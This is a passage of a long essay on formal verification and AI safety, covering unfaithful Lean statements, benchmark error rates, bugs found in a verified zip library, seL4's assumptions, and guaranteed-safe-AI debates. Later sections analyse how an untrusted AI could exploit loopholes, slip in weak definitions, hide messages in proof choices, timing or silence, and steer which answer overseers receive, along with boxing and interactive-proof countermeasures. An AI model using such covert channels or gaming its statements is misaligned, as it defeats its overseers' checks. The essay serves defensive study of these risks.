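**No algorithm can translate faithfully in every case.** Imagine a textbook with an endless numbered list of polynomials that have whole-number coefficients. For the polynomial p, the author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is trivial if N exists and meaningless if it doesn't. A faithful translator therefore has to find out whether

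∃n ∀x₁ … ∀xₖ p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) ≠ 0

The negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem means that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Even a hypothetical device that could decide this for any single n would not be enough, because N might be any of infinitely many numbers. The question is therefore harder than deciding whether a program halts, and Bastounis and colleagues construct other examples that are harder still.

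Lean doesn't prevent a careless translation here. Mathlib's function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. A translation that uses `sInf` sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

This result rules out a program that settles every question of faithfulness, so nobody can build a complete checker for premise 2. It implies nothing about any particular theorem. Programmers can likewise prove that many programs halt, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program. A translator can also make the hidden assumption explicit by writing "if such an N exists" into the statement.

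### Settling the wrong question

A separate argument about the same theorem is over whether OpenAI solved the right problem, not over translation. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can break down with no outside force acting on it. OpenAI's proof depends on a very contrived force. The official problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, allows such a force under option "C", so the result settles the prize question. But three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without one. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett.

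The Lean statement accurately expressed the official problem, which had a loophole that few people had taken seriously for 26 years. An AI system that searches for any proof of a statement will tend to find such loopholes, because exploiting them is often easier than answering the question people care about.

### How often statements are wrong

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found an error in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that AI developers have long used to compare provers. This is the highest measured error rate for formal statements. Most of the Lean versions were also simpler than the original problems.

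In 2026 *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the program certified the defect, for example by finding a counterexample or by proving that the hypotheses contradict each other. The versions overlap and many warnings are false alarms, so neither number gives an error rate. When the auditors corrected some of the problems and tested provers again, some scores fell and others rose, because a flawed statement can be too easy to prove or impossible to prove.

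Translations by AI have similar problems. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to compare three systems' translations with the source texts, and the model rated 54%, 73% and 82% of them as faithful. Some of the others were stronger than the source and therefore harmless. A common fault was translating only part of a statement. For example, one textbook definition introduces three quantities, but its Lean version has only one. Another was adding a hypothesis that isn't in the textbook, which weakens the theorem. Because another AI model judged the translations, these rates are rougher than a count by experts.

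Careful human review reduces the number of wrong formalisations but does not eliminate them. The Formal Conjectures collection, which Google DeepMind started, has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open problems, and someone who knows both Lean and the subject must review each contribution. Even so, its maintainers have had to fix 291 wrong formalisations, about 4% of the collection's current size, and there may be others that nobody has noticed. In more than 80% of the 291 cases, the original text was clear and the formaliser had made the mistake.

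Flawed statements, like kernel bugs, account for a larger share of an AI system's successes when the real problems are hard, so even a 4% rate can matter. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 open problems in a collection have flawed statements. The system might solve 1% of the 960 faithful ones, or about 10. Flawed ones are often easy to prove or refute, so it might settle half of them, or 20. Two thirds of its successes would then be about the wrong statement. DeepMind's experience fits this pattern. It regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the whole collection, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that checking the results by hand mainly turns up wrong formalisations.

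Sometimes a flaw in the formal statement does not matter. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover, on Erdős Problem 124, a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis that would have weakened the result, but Aristotle's proof happened not to use it.

Sometimes the mistake is in the original question. Erdős Problem 978 was originally whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. After several attempts to formalise it, people realised that the question needed more conditions. One is that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides every value of f, because if one did, the answer would be no.

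These figures all measure unintentional errors. A system that writes its own formal statements and is rewarded for each accepted proof has an incentive to write weak statements, so its error rate could be far higher.

### Ways to audit a statement

Someone who wants to rely on a formal theorem can check its statement in four main ways. They are described here roughly from weakest to strongest, and they work best together.

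People should write the formal statement before the AI system starts on the proof, so that the system has no influence on the question. In 2026, for example, people announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and a solution to the Hopf problem, a question about the six-dimensional sphere. Statements of both problems were already in the Formal Conjectures collection, and formal proofs of those statements confirmed the results. Most recent contributions to the collection come from people who use AI tools, so people increasingly review statements rather than write them, which is a weaker protection.

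How long it takes to check a formal statement depends on how many new definitions it needs. Fermat's Last Theorem needs none beyond Mathlib. According to Buzzard, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which doesn't yet have the necessary concepts. If an expert could check 50 lines an hour, reading them would take more than 200 hours, and few people know both Lean and the geometry well enough to try.

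Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including definitions of most of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully, and he thinks the existence of a proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

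This is reasonable evidence, because many mistakes would have made the theorem false. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and nobody could prove that the list was complete. But the argument fails for mistakes that make the theorem easy to prove, such as defining one entry on the list so loosely that every group matches it. A deceptive system would introduce a mistake of that kind.

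People can test a definition on examples where they already know the answer. Formal Conjectures has 2,144 such tests and 608 broader statements about its definitions, which together make up over a third of the collection.

The tests have to include cases that should fail. Suppose someone tests Karazoupis's altered condition with n = 20 and the pair (3, 17). It passes, as it should, because 20 − 20 = 0. Every other correct pair passes too. The flaw appears only when someone tries a pair that should fail, such as (3, 3). If a theorem has hypotheses, finding one object that satisfies them all shows that the theorem isn't vacuous. People can also ask a prover to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, although failing to find one doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent.

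Some of this can be automated. The checkers in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* look for risky patterns such as subtraction of natural numbers. They try to prove that the subtraction can't go below zero, and issue a warning if they can't. Such a check takes almost no effort to run and should catch the altered Goldbach theorem, but it can't determine whether a definition matches what a mathematician meant.

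Tests are easy to write for small objects but much harder for the sporadic groups. The largest of these has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, so nobody can check it by listing them.

**Proofs that the definitions behave as expected.** A general proof covers infinitely many cases. For Goldbach's conjecture, one could ask for a proof that the condition on p, q and n holds exactly when p + q = n. No such proof exists for the altered condition, because p = 3, q = 3 and n = 20 is a counterexample. The best properties to prove are those that only the intended object has, since a definition that satisfies them can't be wrong in any way that matters.

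An untrusted AI system can write these proofs, because the kernel checks them. People still have to choose the properties and read their formal statements, which may need further definitions. If the system chooses the properties, it can pick ones that its flawed definition satisfies. The proofs can also take substantial work when the definition is long. For example, proving that a proposed sporadic group has the right size and is simple may be a research-level problem.

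Two groups can formalise the same theorem separately and then prove in Lean that their versions agree. A mistake survives this check only if both groups made it. The groups need to prove that their definitions describe the same objects, not just that their theorems are equivalent. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so once both theorems have been proved, proving them equivalent takes one line and doesn't show that they mean the same thing.

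Proving that two definitions of the same concept agree can take a lot of extra work, even when both are right. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives the example of perfect sets in topology. An early benchmark described them in terms of cluster points because Mathlib had no definition yet, and a later version used the definition Mathlib had since added. Mathematicians switch between the two without comment, but in Lean someone has to prove that they agree. *FormaTheoria* (2026), on an effort to formalise the literature on finite simple groups, reports the same difficulty on a larger scale. Different books define the same object in different ways, so formalisations that are faithful to their own sources may not be compatible with each other.

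If there are thousands of lines of new definitions, the groups would have to write everything twice and then connect the two versions piece by piece. AI models can do much of this work, but two translations by the same model are likely to share mistakes, and so are translations by two groups that start from the same ambiguous sentence.

An easier substitute is to have AI models compare the statement with its source. Asher had one agent report differences between the Lean code and the papers, and a second agent challenge the report. GPT‑6 Astra took about three minutes to describe each of the two differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. A specific complaint from a model is useful because a person can check it. If the model finds nothing wrong, that is much weaker evidence, as Meta's textbooks showed.

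## Theorems about software and the physical world

In pure mathematics, auditing a statement means comparing a formal definition with a mathematical idea. A theorem about the safety of a program or a device also has to match a physical object. Suppose the owners of an office building want a proof that their lift is safe. The argument runs through four stages:

1. The wish: nobody gets hurt because the lift moves with its doors open.
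2. The specification, a formal statement of what the lift must never do: the motor never runs while the doors are open.
3. The model: the control program, written in a formal language, together with an idealised door sensor that always reads correctly.
4. The deployed system: the real motor, doors, sensor and wiring, and the chip that runs the program.

A proof covers the link between the specification and the model. It can establish that the modelled program never starts the motor while the modelled doors are open. People have to judge whether the specification captures the wish and check whether the model matches the lift in their building. If dirt jams the sensor so that it always reads "closed", the motor can run with the doors open even though the proof is still valid. Kang and Kim's condition about the schema concerns this link between the model and the actual lift, which no proof checker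 tests.

### Two bugs in a verified library

zlib is a widely used library, written in C, for compressing data. In early 2026 AI agents rewrote it in Lean and proved the new version, lean-zip, correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk given that March, described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems is that

decompress(compress(d)) = d

for every string of bytes d shorter than 1,024³ bytes, at every compression level. "Every possible input" therefore means every input below about a gigabyte. The theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, in which case nothing would get any smaller. lean-zip has further proofs about the compressed format, so it isn't empty in this way, but the headline theorem alone doesn't rule it out. Nor does that theorem cover a file that an attacker wrote by hand, because it concerns only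 data that `compress` has produced.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer tested lean-zip in April by having a Claude agent attack it over a weekend. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it learned that the code was verified. For about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two bugs.

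One was in the archive parser, which reads the headers of a ZIP file. The parser requested as much memory as the header gave for the compressed data, without checking that size against the size of the actual file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program makes this check and does not crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the memory-management code behind one of the September proofs of `False`. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. It did the addition in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible n, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should have been 2⁶⁴ + 23 but came out as 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed a far larger read into that space, which could overwrite the memory beyond it. A 156-byte ZIP file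 could also trigger the bug. According to Lean's release notes (2026), version 4.29.1 fixed it on 14 April, and such a request now produces an out-of-memory error.

Neither bug contradicts a theorem. lean-zip had no theorems about the archive parser. Its developers could have prevented the parser bug if they had thought to specify that it must never request more memory than the file justifies. But no theorem about lean-zip's Lean code would have caught the runtime bug. In Lean's logic, a byte array is a mathematical object with no address in memory, and a separate C++ program stores the real one. Every proof about a Lean program assumes that this C++ program behaves as the logic describes.

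The clean result for lean-zip's own code is encouraging, though the agent attributed much of it to Lean's type system, which also prevents many memory errors in unverified Lean programs. A 2011 study cited in the same post is better evidence for the proofs themselves. Researchers tested CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

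### What seL4's proof assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its developers proved that it behaves exactly as specified, and according to the seL4 website this rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows. The original paper, *seL4*, covered 8,700 lines of C and assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. Since then the developers have used automatic tools to verify the compiler's output on some processors, so users of those no longer have to trust the compiler.

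seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The main items are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in the right starting state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- No other device, such as a network card with direct access to memory, overwrites the kernel.
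- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information can travel.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. Their model leaves out timing, and a program can sometimes work out a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem still holds for the channels in the model, but it does not prove that secrets cannot leak in other ways.

They also write that these assumptions are much more likely to cause problems than an error in the proof checker. Anyone sceptical about a verified operating system should therefore start with the assembly code and the network card. A list of assumptions like this one gives them a few specific things to inspect instead of thousands of lines of code. Some assumption about the physical world will always remain, because a cosmic ray can change a bit in memory regardless of any proof.

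People can test whether a model matches the real thing, even though they can't prove that it does. The investment firm Paradigm has written a formal model in Lean of Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. Solidity has no formal specification other than its compiler, so there was nothing to prove the model against. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* predicts that many differences between the model and the compiler remain undetected, and it announces a contest in which people score points for finding them. If people stop finding differences, Paradigm will have good experimental evidence that the model is accurate, which is the same kind of evidence that testers have always had.

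### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to extend proofs from software to most of the world's dangerous equipment. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Provably compliant hardware would run only programs that pass this check. A "provable contract" would be a secure chip that controls a device, such as a drone or a DNA synthesiser, and checks a proof or a cryptographic signature before the device acts.

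Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to defeat all of them.

In their approach, a neural network would discover an algorithm, and other tools would extract it as ordinary code. People would then verify that code rather than the large network itself. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what it had learned into Python, and a proof in the verification language Dafny then established that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

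Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI. They base this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem (distinct from his incompleteness theorems), which implies that a statement true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. They argue that, because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, then some course of events violates it, and a powerful AI may find that course of events.

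This is correct for a finite mathematical model, where a proof could in principle check every state. But the shortest proof might be too long for any computer to store, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever find a proof. The argument also doesn't show that the model matches the device. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this gap and list measuring and bounding the error when a computation represents a physical system among their open problems.

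So far the programme has advanced furthest in software. Lean's developers (2026) presented Signal Shot in June, a project to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust code. Signal is running it with the Lean FRO and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation. Encrypted messaging was among the early targets Tegmark and Omohundro suggested. It suits formal verification because much of what users want from it, such as keeping messages unreadable without the key, already has a mathematical definition.

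### Guaranteed safe AI

Both of them were part of the larger group that wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which makes the missing link an explicit part of the design. The paper describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's output affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

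They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. For example, the lowest grade for world models is having none. Higher grades include learned simulators that nobody can inspect, and the highest are for models that experts have fully audited and models proven to simplify the laws of physics without introducing errors.

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a flat "never". Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof establishes that, in the model, the system stays safe for n steps. The real system then stays safe with probability at least

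(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The true probability may be higher. The framework therefore allows for short deployments, each verified afresh, and for a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system if they diverge. People have to estimate ε by observing the world, and if they underestimate it, the guaranteed probability is too high by a corresponding amount.

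To write all these proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a mathematics-only system, an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and has read only mathematics and computer science. They argue that it would never encounter actions that could meaningfully influence the world. This argument relies on premise 5, and the general-purpose models behind the best-known formal proofs of 2026 are not systems of this kind.

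### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) starts from the point that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool checked the code for flaws but guaranteed nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

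Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. The model must allow everything that can really happen, but it may also allow things that can't. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation, and a proof that covers everything the model allows also covers everything that can really happen.

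The logic is right, but such a model can be too permissive to be useful. To allow for dirt in the lift, a sound model would have to let the sensor read "closed" at any time. No program that relies on that one sensor could then be proved safe. A proof becomes possible if the engineers install two sensors and assume that at most one fails at a time. The value of that proof depends on whether a power surge can knock out both.

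Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes a related complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down where others can challenge them. seL4's list shows how useful that can be, but the item about information leaks on the same list shows that a written assumption can still be false.

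Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a modern AI model contains far too many numbers to reason about formally. The proponents largely agree, so they would have a gatekeeper check a proof of each output instead.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects, as critics of Scientist AI did, that a simple loop turns a tool into an agent. Omohundro replies, in a comment below Ammann's post, that this is why the infrastructure itself must be able to refuse unproved actions. But an agent could still act through any device that lacks a gatekeeper.

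Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Its circuits might contain a manufacturing defect or a back door, and a user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular system. This prevents someone from attaching the proof to different software, but it can't detect a badly made transistor. Ammann accepts that the hardware must be trustworthy too, so people would still have to inspect it and control how it is made.

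Dickson and Ammann have each turned out partly right about timing. Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems, but not to help much with modelling the world until it was too late to matter. Ammann expected AI assistants to speed up both. Proving has advanced faster than most people imagined, as lean-zip and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem show. Those successes were in software and mathematics, where definitions are exact, so they don't settle whether AI can build reliable models of messier things.

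The two sides disagree less about individual applications than their titles suggest. Ammann recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and considers it a poor fit for chatbots because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates cite these well-understood fields to argue that the method is feasible, and the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. This seems to me the most damaging criticism of the programme as a plan for AI safety, though it does not weaken the case for verified power grids.

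### "This molecule is safe for people"

Biology is where the critics press hardest. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that software for designing molecules would not go ahead unless its designs were "provably safe for humans", which Hatfield-Dodds compares to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. For a molecule m, a first attempt at the specification might be

∀x ∀d ≤ D ¬Harm(x, m, d)

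which means that no dose d up to the limit D harms any person x. The formula is short and looks precise, but it leaves "Harm" undefined.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague predicate and that people disagree about some cases. A drug that causes drowsiness is dangerous for a driver but welcome to someone who can't sleep. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to substitute a measurable property of a molecule m, such as "m does not bind to any of these 200 proteins". A proof can establish this within a model of binding, but a molecule can pass the test and still be poisonous in some other way. An AI system that searches millions of candidates for one that passes is more likely to find such a molecule. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

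A specification can also fail because the range of x is too narrow. Doctors prescribed thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and it caused severe birth defects. A specification that covered only the person taking the pill would have missed them.

Even with a perfect definition of harm, the proof would still need a model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a complete theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Researchers have to get those facts from data, and the proof can be no more reliable than the data. According to Dickson, a full simulation of the body is far off. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

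Ammann replies that a narrower question may not need a simulated body. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could model whether any protein in the virus would interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. This improves on simulating 36 trillion cells, but it covers infection and not poisoning. The model must also never miss a real interaction, and only laboratory work can show whether it does.

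Omohundro replied in a comment below Ammann's post that the plan was always for a biosafety board, rather than a machine, to decide which DNA sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would establish that the synthesiser makes nothing else, so the proof would not need a definition of safety. That specification is exact, and engineers could plausibly prove that the control software meets it. But such a proof would guarantee much less than a proof that a new design is safe for humans, because a new medicine would not be on the list until people had tested it in the usual way.

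## What the output can carry besides the theorem

People can audit a formal statement line by line and still receive a great deal they never asked for. A proof checker accepts every valid proof, whatever else a reader might find in it, so it does nothing to ensure premise 3, that readers receive nothing the system has chosen beyond the truth of the statement.

A proof of the statement "some whole number is below 5" has to name such a number, and 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 all work. Anyone who opens the file can see which number the author picked, so an author and a reader who had agreed on a code beforehand could use it to send any one of five messages. Choosing among N proofs conveys log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Five proofs give about 2.3 bits.

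Longer proofs leave much more room. If a proof has 20 lemmas and none depends on another, the author can put them in any of 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Choosing one conveys about 61 bits, enough to spell any 12-letter word. If each of the 13 million lines in Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could be worded in two ways, the file would have room for 1.6 million characters of text, or about three novels. This capacity is not evidence that the file contains a hidden message.

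Engineers who run the kernel without opening the file won't receive a message hidden in the proof, but another AI system that later trains on the file might. The choice of proof can also do harm without a hidden message. Suppose the theorem is that there is a program that sorts every list correctly. The proof may contain such a program, and the system chooses which of the many correct programs people will install.

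In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) worried that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also contain "an encoding of some terrible threat". A commenter explained that the danger is correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

### Explanations, timing and silence

A system can make other choices besides how to write the proof. An explanation in English has the most room for content other than the theorem, and the kernel checks none of it. People can refuse explanations, but then they have to work out the ideas in the proof themselves.

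If the system decides which theorems to offer, it also influences what people work on next. Picking one theorem from a million conveys about 20 bits, but the influence on research may matter far more. People can avoid this by choosing the theorems themselves.

A system can also convey information by choosing when to answer. If it can reply at any second within an hour, it has 3,600 options, or nearly 12 bits. Christiano's design fixes this easily with a filter that accepts messages only during a set period, such as the first ten minutes, and always reports the result exactly when that period ends.

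Silence is the hardest signal to deal with. Because a system may fail to find a proof, its operators have to accept some unanswered questions, and a system that has found a proof can pretend that it hasn't. This lets it send up to one bit per question. A commenter on a later proposal asks, "Can you conquer the world in one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less?" and answers, "Maybe." Sending a kilobyte this way would take about 8,000 questions.

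### The one-bit oracle

Alice's provability oracle removes nearly all of these choices. Earlier in Eliezer Yudkowsky's unfinished dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, she proposes asking the AI only which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that nobody can trust the answer, because the AI might choose the policy that later helps a hostile AI.

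Her final version also gives a one-bit answer, but to a question about a theorem chosen in advance, and Bob agrees that it "might actually work". The AI has less control over this bit than over the one about the policies, where it can give either answer. If the theorem has no proof, a working verifier outputs 0 whatever the AI does. If there is a proof and the AI finds it, the AI can submit it and get a 1 or withhold it and get a 0.

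A user of comparator can come fairly close to this without thermite by writing the challenge file, running the tool, looking only at whether it accepts, and deleting the solution unread.

They also lose everything the proof could have taught them. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that proofs of great conjectures usually do more than settle them. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, made major progress on the modularity conjecture, a much broader claim that other mathematicians proved in full a few years later.

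### Recovering an answer with yes-or-no questions

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, also from 2010, Christiano writes that people can give a boxed AI a problem with exactly one answer and release the answer only if it passes a check. If a problem has several answers, the AI influences people by choosing one. So people should add a rule that leaves a single acceptable answer, such as "the shortest proof, and the alphabetically first if several are equally short".

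A checker can't tell from one proof whether a shorter one exists. But people can find the right proof themselves by asking a series of one-bit questions. A small puzzle shows how. There are five weights, of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 kilograms, and someone wants a selection that weighs exactly 11. They write each selection as five digits, with 1 for a weight that is in it and 0 for one that isn't. Three selections work:

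- 00110, which is 5 + 6
- 01001, which is 3 + 8
- 11010, which is 2 + 3 + 6

The rule picks 00110, which comes first in numerical order. For each question below, the AI sends a selection to a checker if it has one, and the people see only "yes" or "no".

| Question | Answer | What the people know |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution? | yes | at least one exists |
| One that starts with 0? | yes | 0 |
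| With 00? | yes | 00 |
| With 000? | no | 001 |
| With 0010? | no | 0011 |
| With 00110? | yes | 00110 |

That takes six questions, one to establish that a solution exists and one for each digit. The same method works for proofs, but they are longer and people don't know their length in advance. Christiano first finds the shortest length and then each digit, using about two questions per bit. A proof of ten million bits would need about 20 million questions.

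He also describes a much faster method. People find the length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about 40 questions for a proof of up to a trillion bits. Then they add random conditions, each of which about half of all candidate proofs satisfy. If N proofs have the right length, about N/2ᵏ of them satisfy all k conditions. Another 40 or so questions, for a total of about 80, locate the k that leaves just one proof, and the filter can then release that proof whole. This gives a random proof of that length instead of the alphabetically first, which is just as good because the AI still didn't choose it.

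Both methods depend on the AI answering "yes" whenever it can. Suppose the AI knows all three solutions to the puzzle but stays silent when asked for one that starts with 0. The people conclude that the first digit is 1, continue, and arrive at 11010. If it answers that question honestly and stays silent on the next, they arrive at 01001. Either way, they get a correct solution and see no sign that anything went wrong, but the AI has chosen which solution they got, which the rule about the first solution was supposed to prevent.

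### Proving a "no"

A checker can confirm a "yes", but a "no" means only that the AI sent nothing valid. Fischer (2022), in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, proposes to fix this limitation with interactive proofs. In these, a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a much weaker verifier by answering its questions. The verifier chooses some of the questions at random, so a lying prover can't prepare for them.

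The basic trick works even on a tiny case. Suppose a prover claims that no values of x and y make the formula "x and y" true. The claim is false, because the formula is true when x and y are both true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes the product xy, and the sum of xy over all four combinations counts the ways to make the formula true. That sum is 1, but the prover claims it is 0.

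1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, with x left open. The honest reply is x·0 + x·1 = x.
2. The verifier puts x = 0 and x = 1 into the reply and adds the results, which must give the claimed total. The honest reply gives 1 and would expose the lie, so the prover sends another formula, such as the constant 0.
3. The verifier picks a random number r from 0 to 100, doing all arithmetic modulo 101, and works out the true value at x = r, which is r. The prover's formula gives 0. The two agree only if r happens to be 0, so the lie survives with probability 1/101.

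This works because two different straight lines meet in at most one point. Replacing 101 with a large enough prime makes the chance of missing a lie as small as anyone likes. For a formula with 100 variables, the verifier handles one variable per round and never has to go through all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that the method lets a verifier with a modest amount of time check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it would take exponentially long. Finding perfect play in many board games, generalised to boards of any size, is a problem of this kind. So is finding the first proof of a given theorem within a length limit, since a computer could try the candidates in order, erasing each before starting the next.

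In the puzzle, the AI would then have to prove each "no" as well as each "yes". It couldn't prove that no solution starts with 0, because one does. The people would either get 00110 or see that the AI had stopped answering.

Fischer didn't know how much extra work this would mean for the prover. It was impractical in the older protocols, whose provers typically build a formula's complete truth table, which doubles in size with every variable, according to *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024). In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) built the prover on a compact way of storing formulas that some existing solvers already use. The extra work then grew only in proportion to the work of solving the problem. The chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most 1 in 10 billion, and repeating the check makes it smaller.

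The latest version is less suitable for an AI that nobody trusts. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the kind of proof that modern SAT solvers produce. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary checker, while the provers took about 150 times as long as an ordinary solver. But the protocol needs either two provers that don't communicate or one that answers certain questions without regard to earlier ones, and the verifier can't check either condition. Czerner and colleagues therefore recommend it for catching errors, not for security against an attacker. Two copies of the same AI model would be a particularly bad choice of provers, since each can guess what the other will do.

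These formulas are also tiny beside a modern Lean proof. For now, interactive proofs answer Fischer's question about cost only for small problems.

### Random conditions and short lists

Fischer returned to the problem two years later with a less demanding method, described in *how to safely use an optimizer* (2024). People pick a random rule that gives every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, and they accept only answers numbered 0. They no longer insist on a single acceptable answer.

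Suppose a question has a trillion acceptable answers, and 1,000 of them are dangerous because they also serve some aim of the AI's. With m = 100 million, about 10,000 acceptable answers survive. The chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most 1,000 in 100 million, or 1 in 100,000. The AI has to work harder to find an answer, but almost certainly none of the answers it can find is dangerous.

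Nobody knows the real numbers, so people have to guess m. If the AI doesn't answer, they will be tempted to lower m and try again. Fischer warns that a deceptive AI could wait for them to do so. At m = 1,000, about one dangerous answer survives on average.

The writer Gwern objected that Fischer was wrong to assume dangerous answers are rare, since most ordinary plans are unsafe through carelessness. In Gwern's example, an AI planning a cure for cancer has only one bit of freedom, the choice between two respectable databases. It picks the one with a history of shipping with default passwords, and its own code leaks onto the internet. Fischer replied that people could defend against ordinary carelessness much more easily than against an adversary, for instance by keeping the AI's computer offline. Gwern's objection has less force for a mathematical proof, since a careless proof doesn't leak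 anything, and another commenter thought that getting formal proofs this way was "likely to not kill you".

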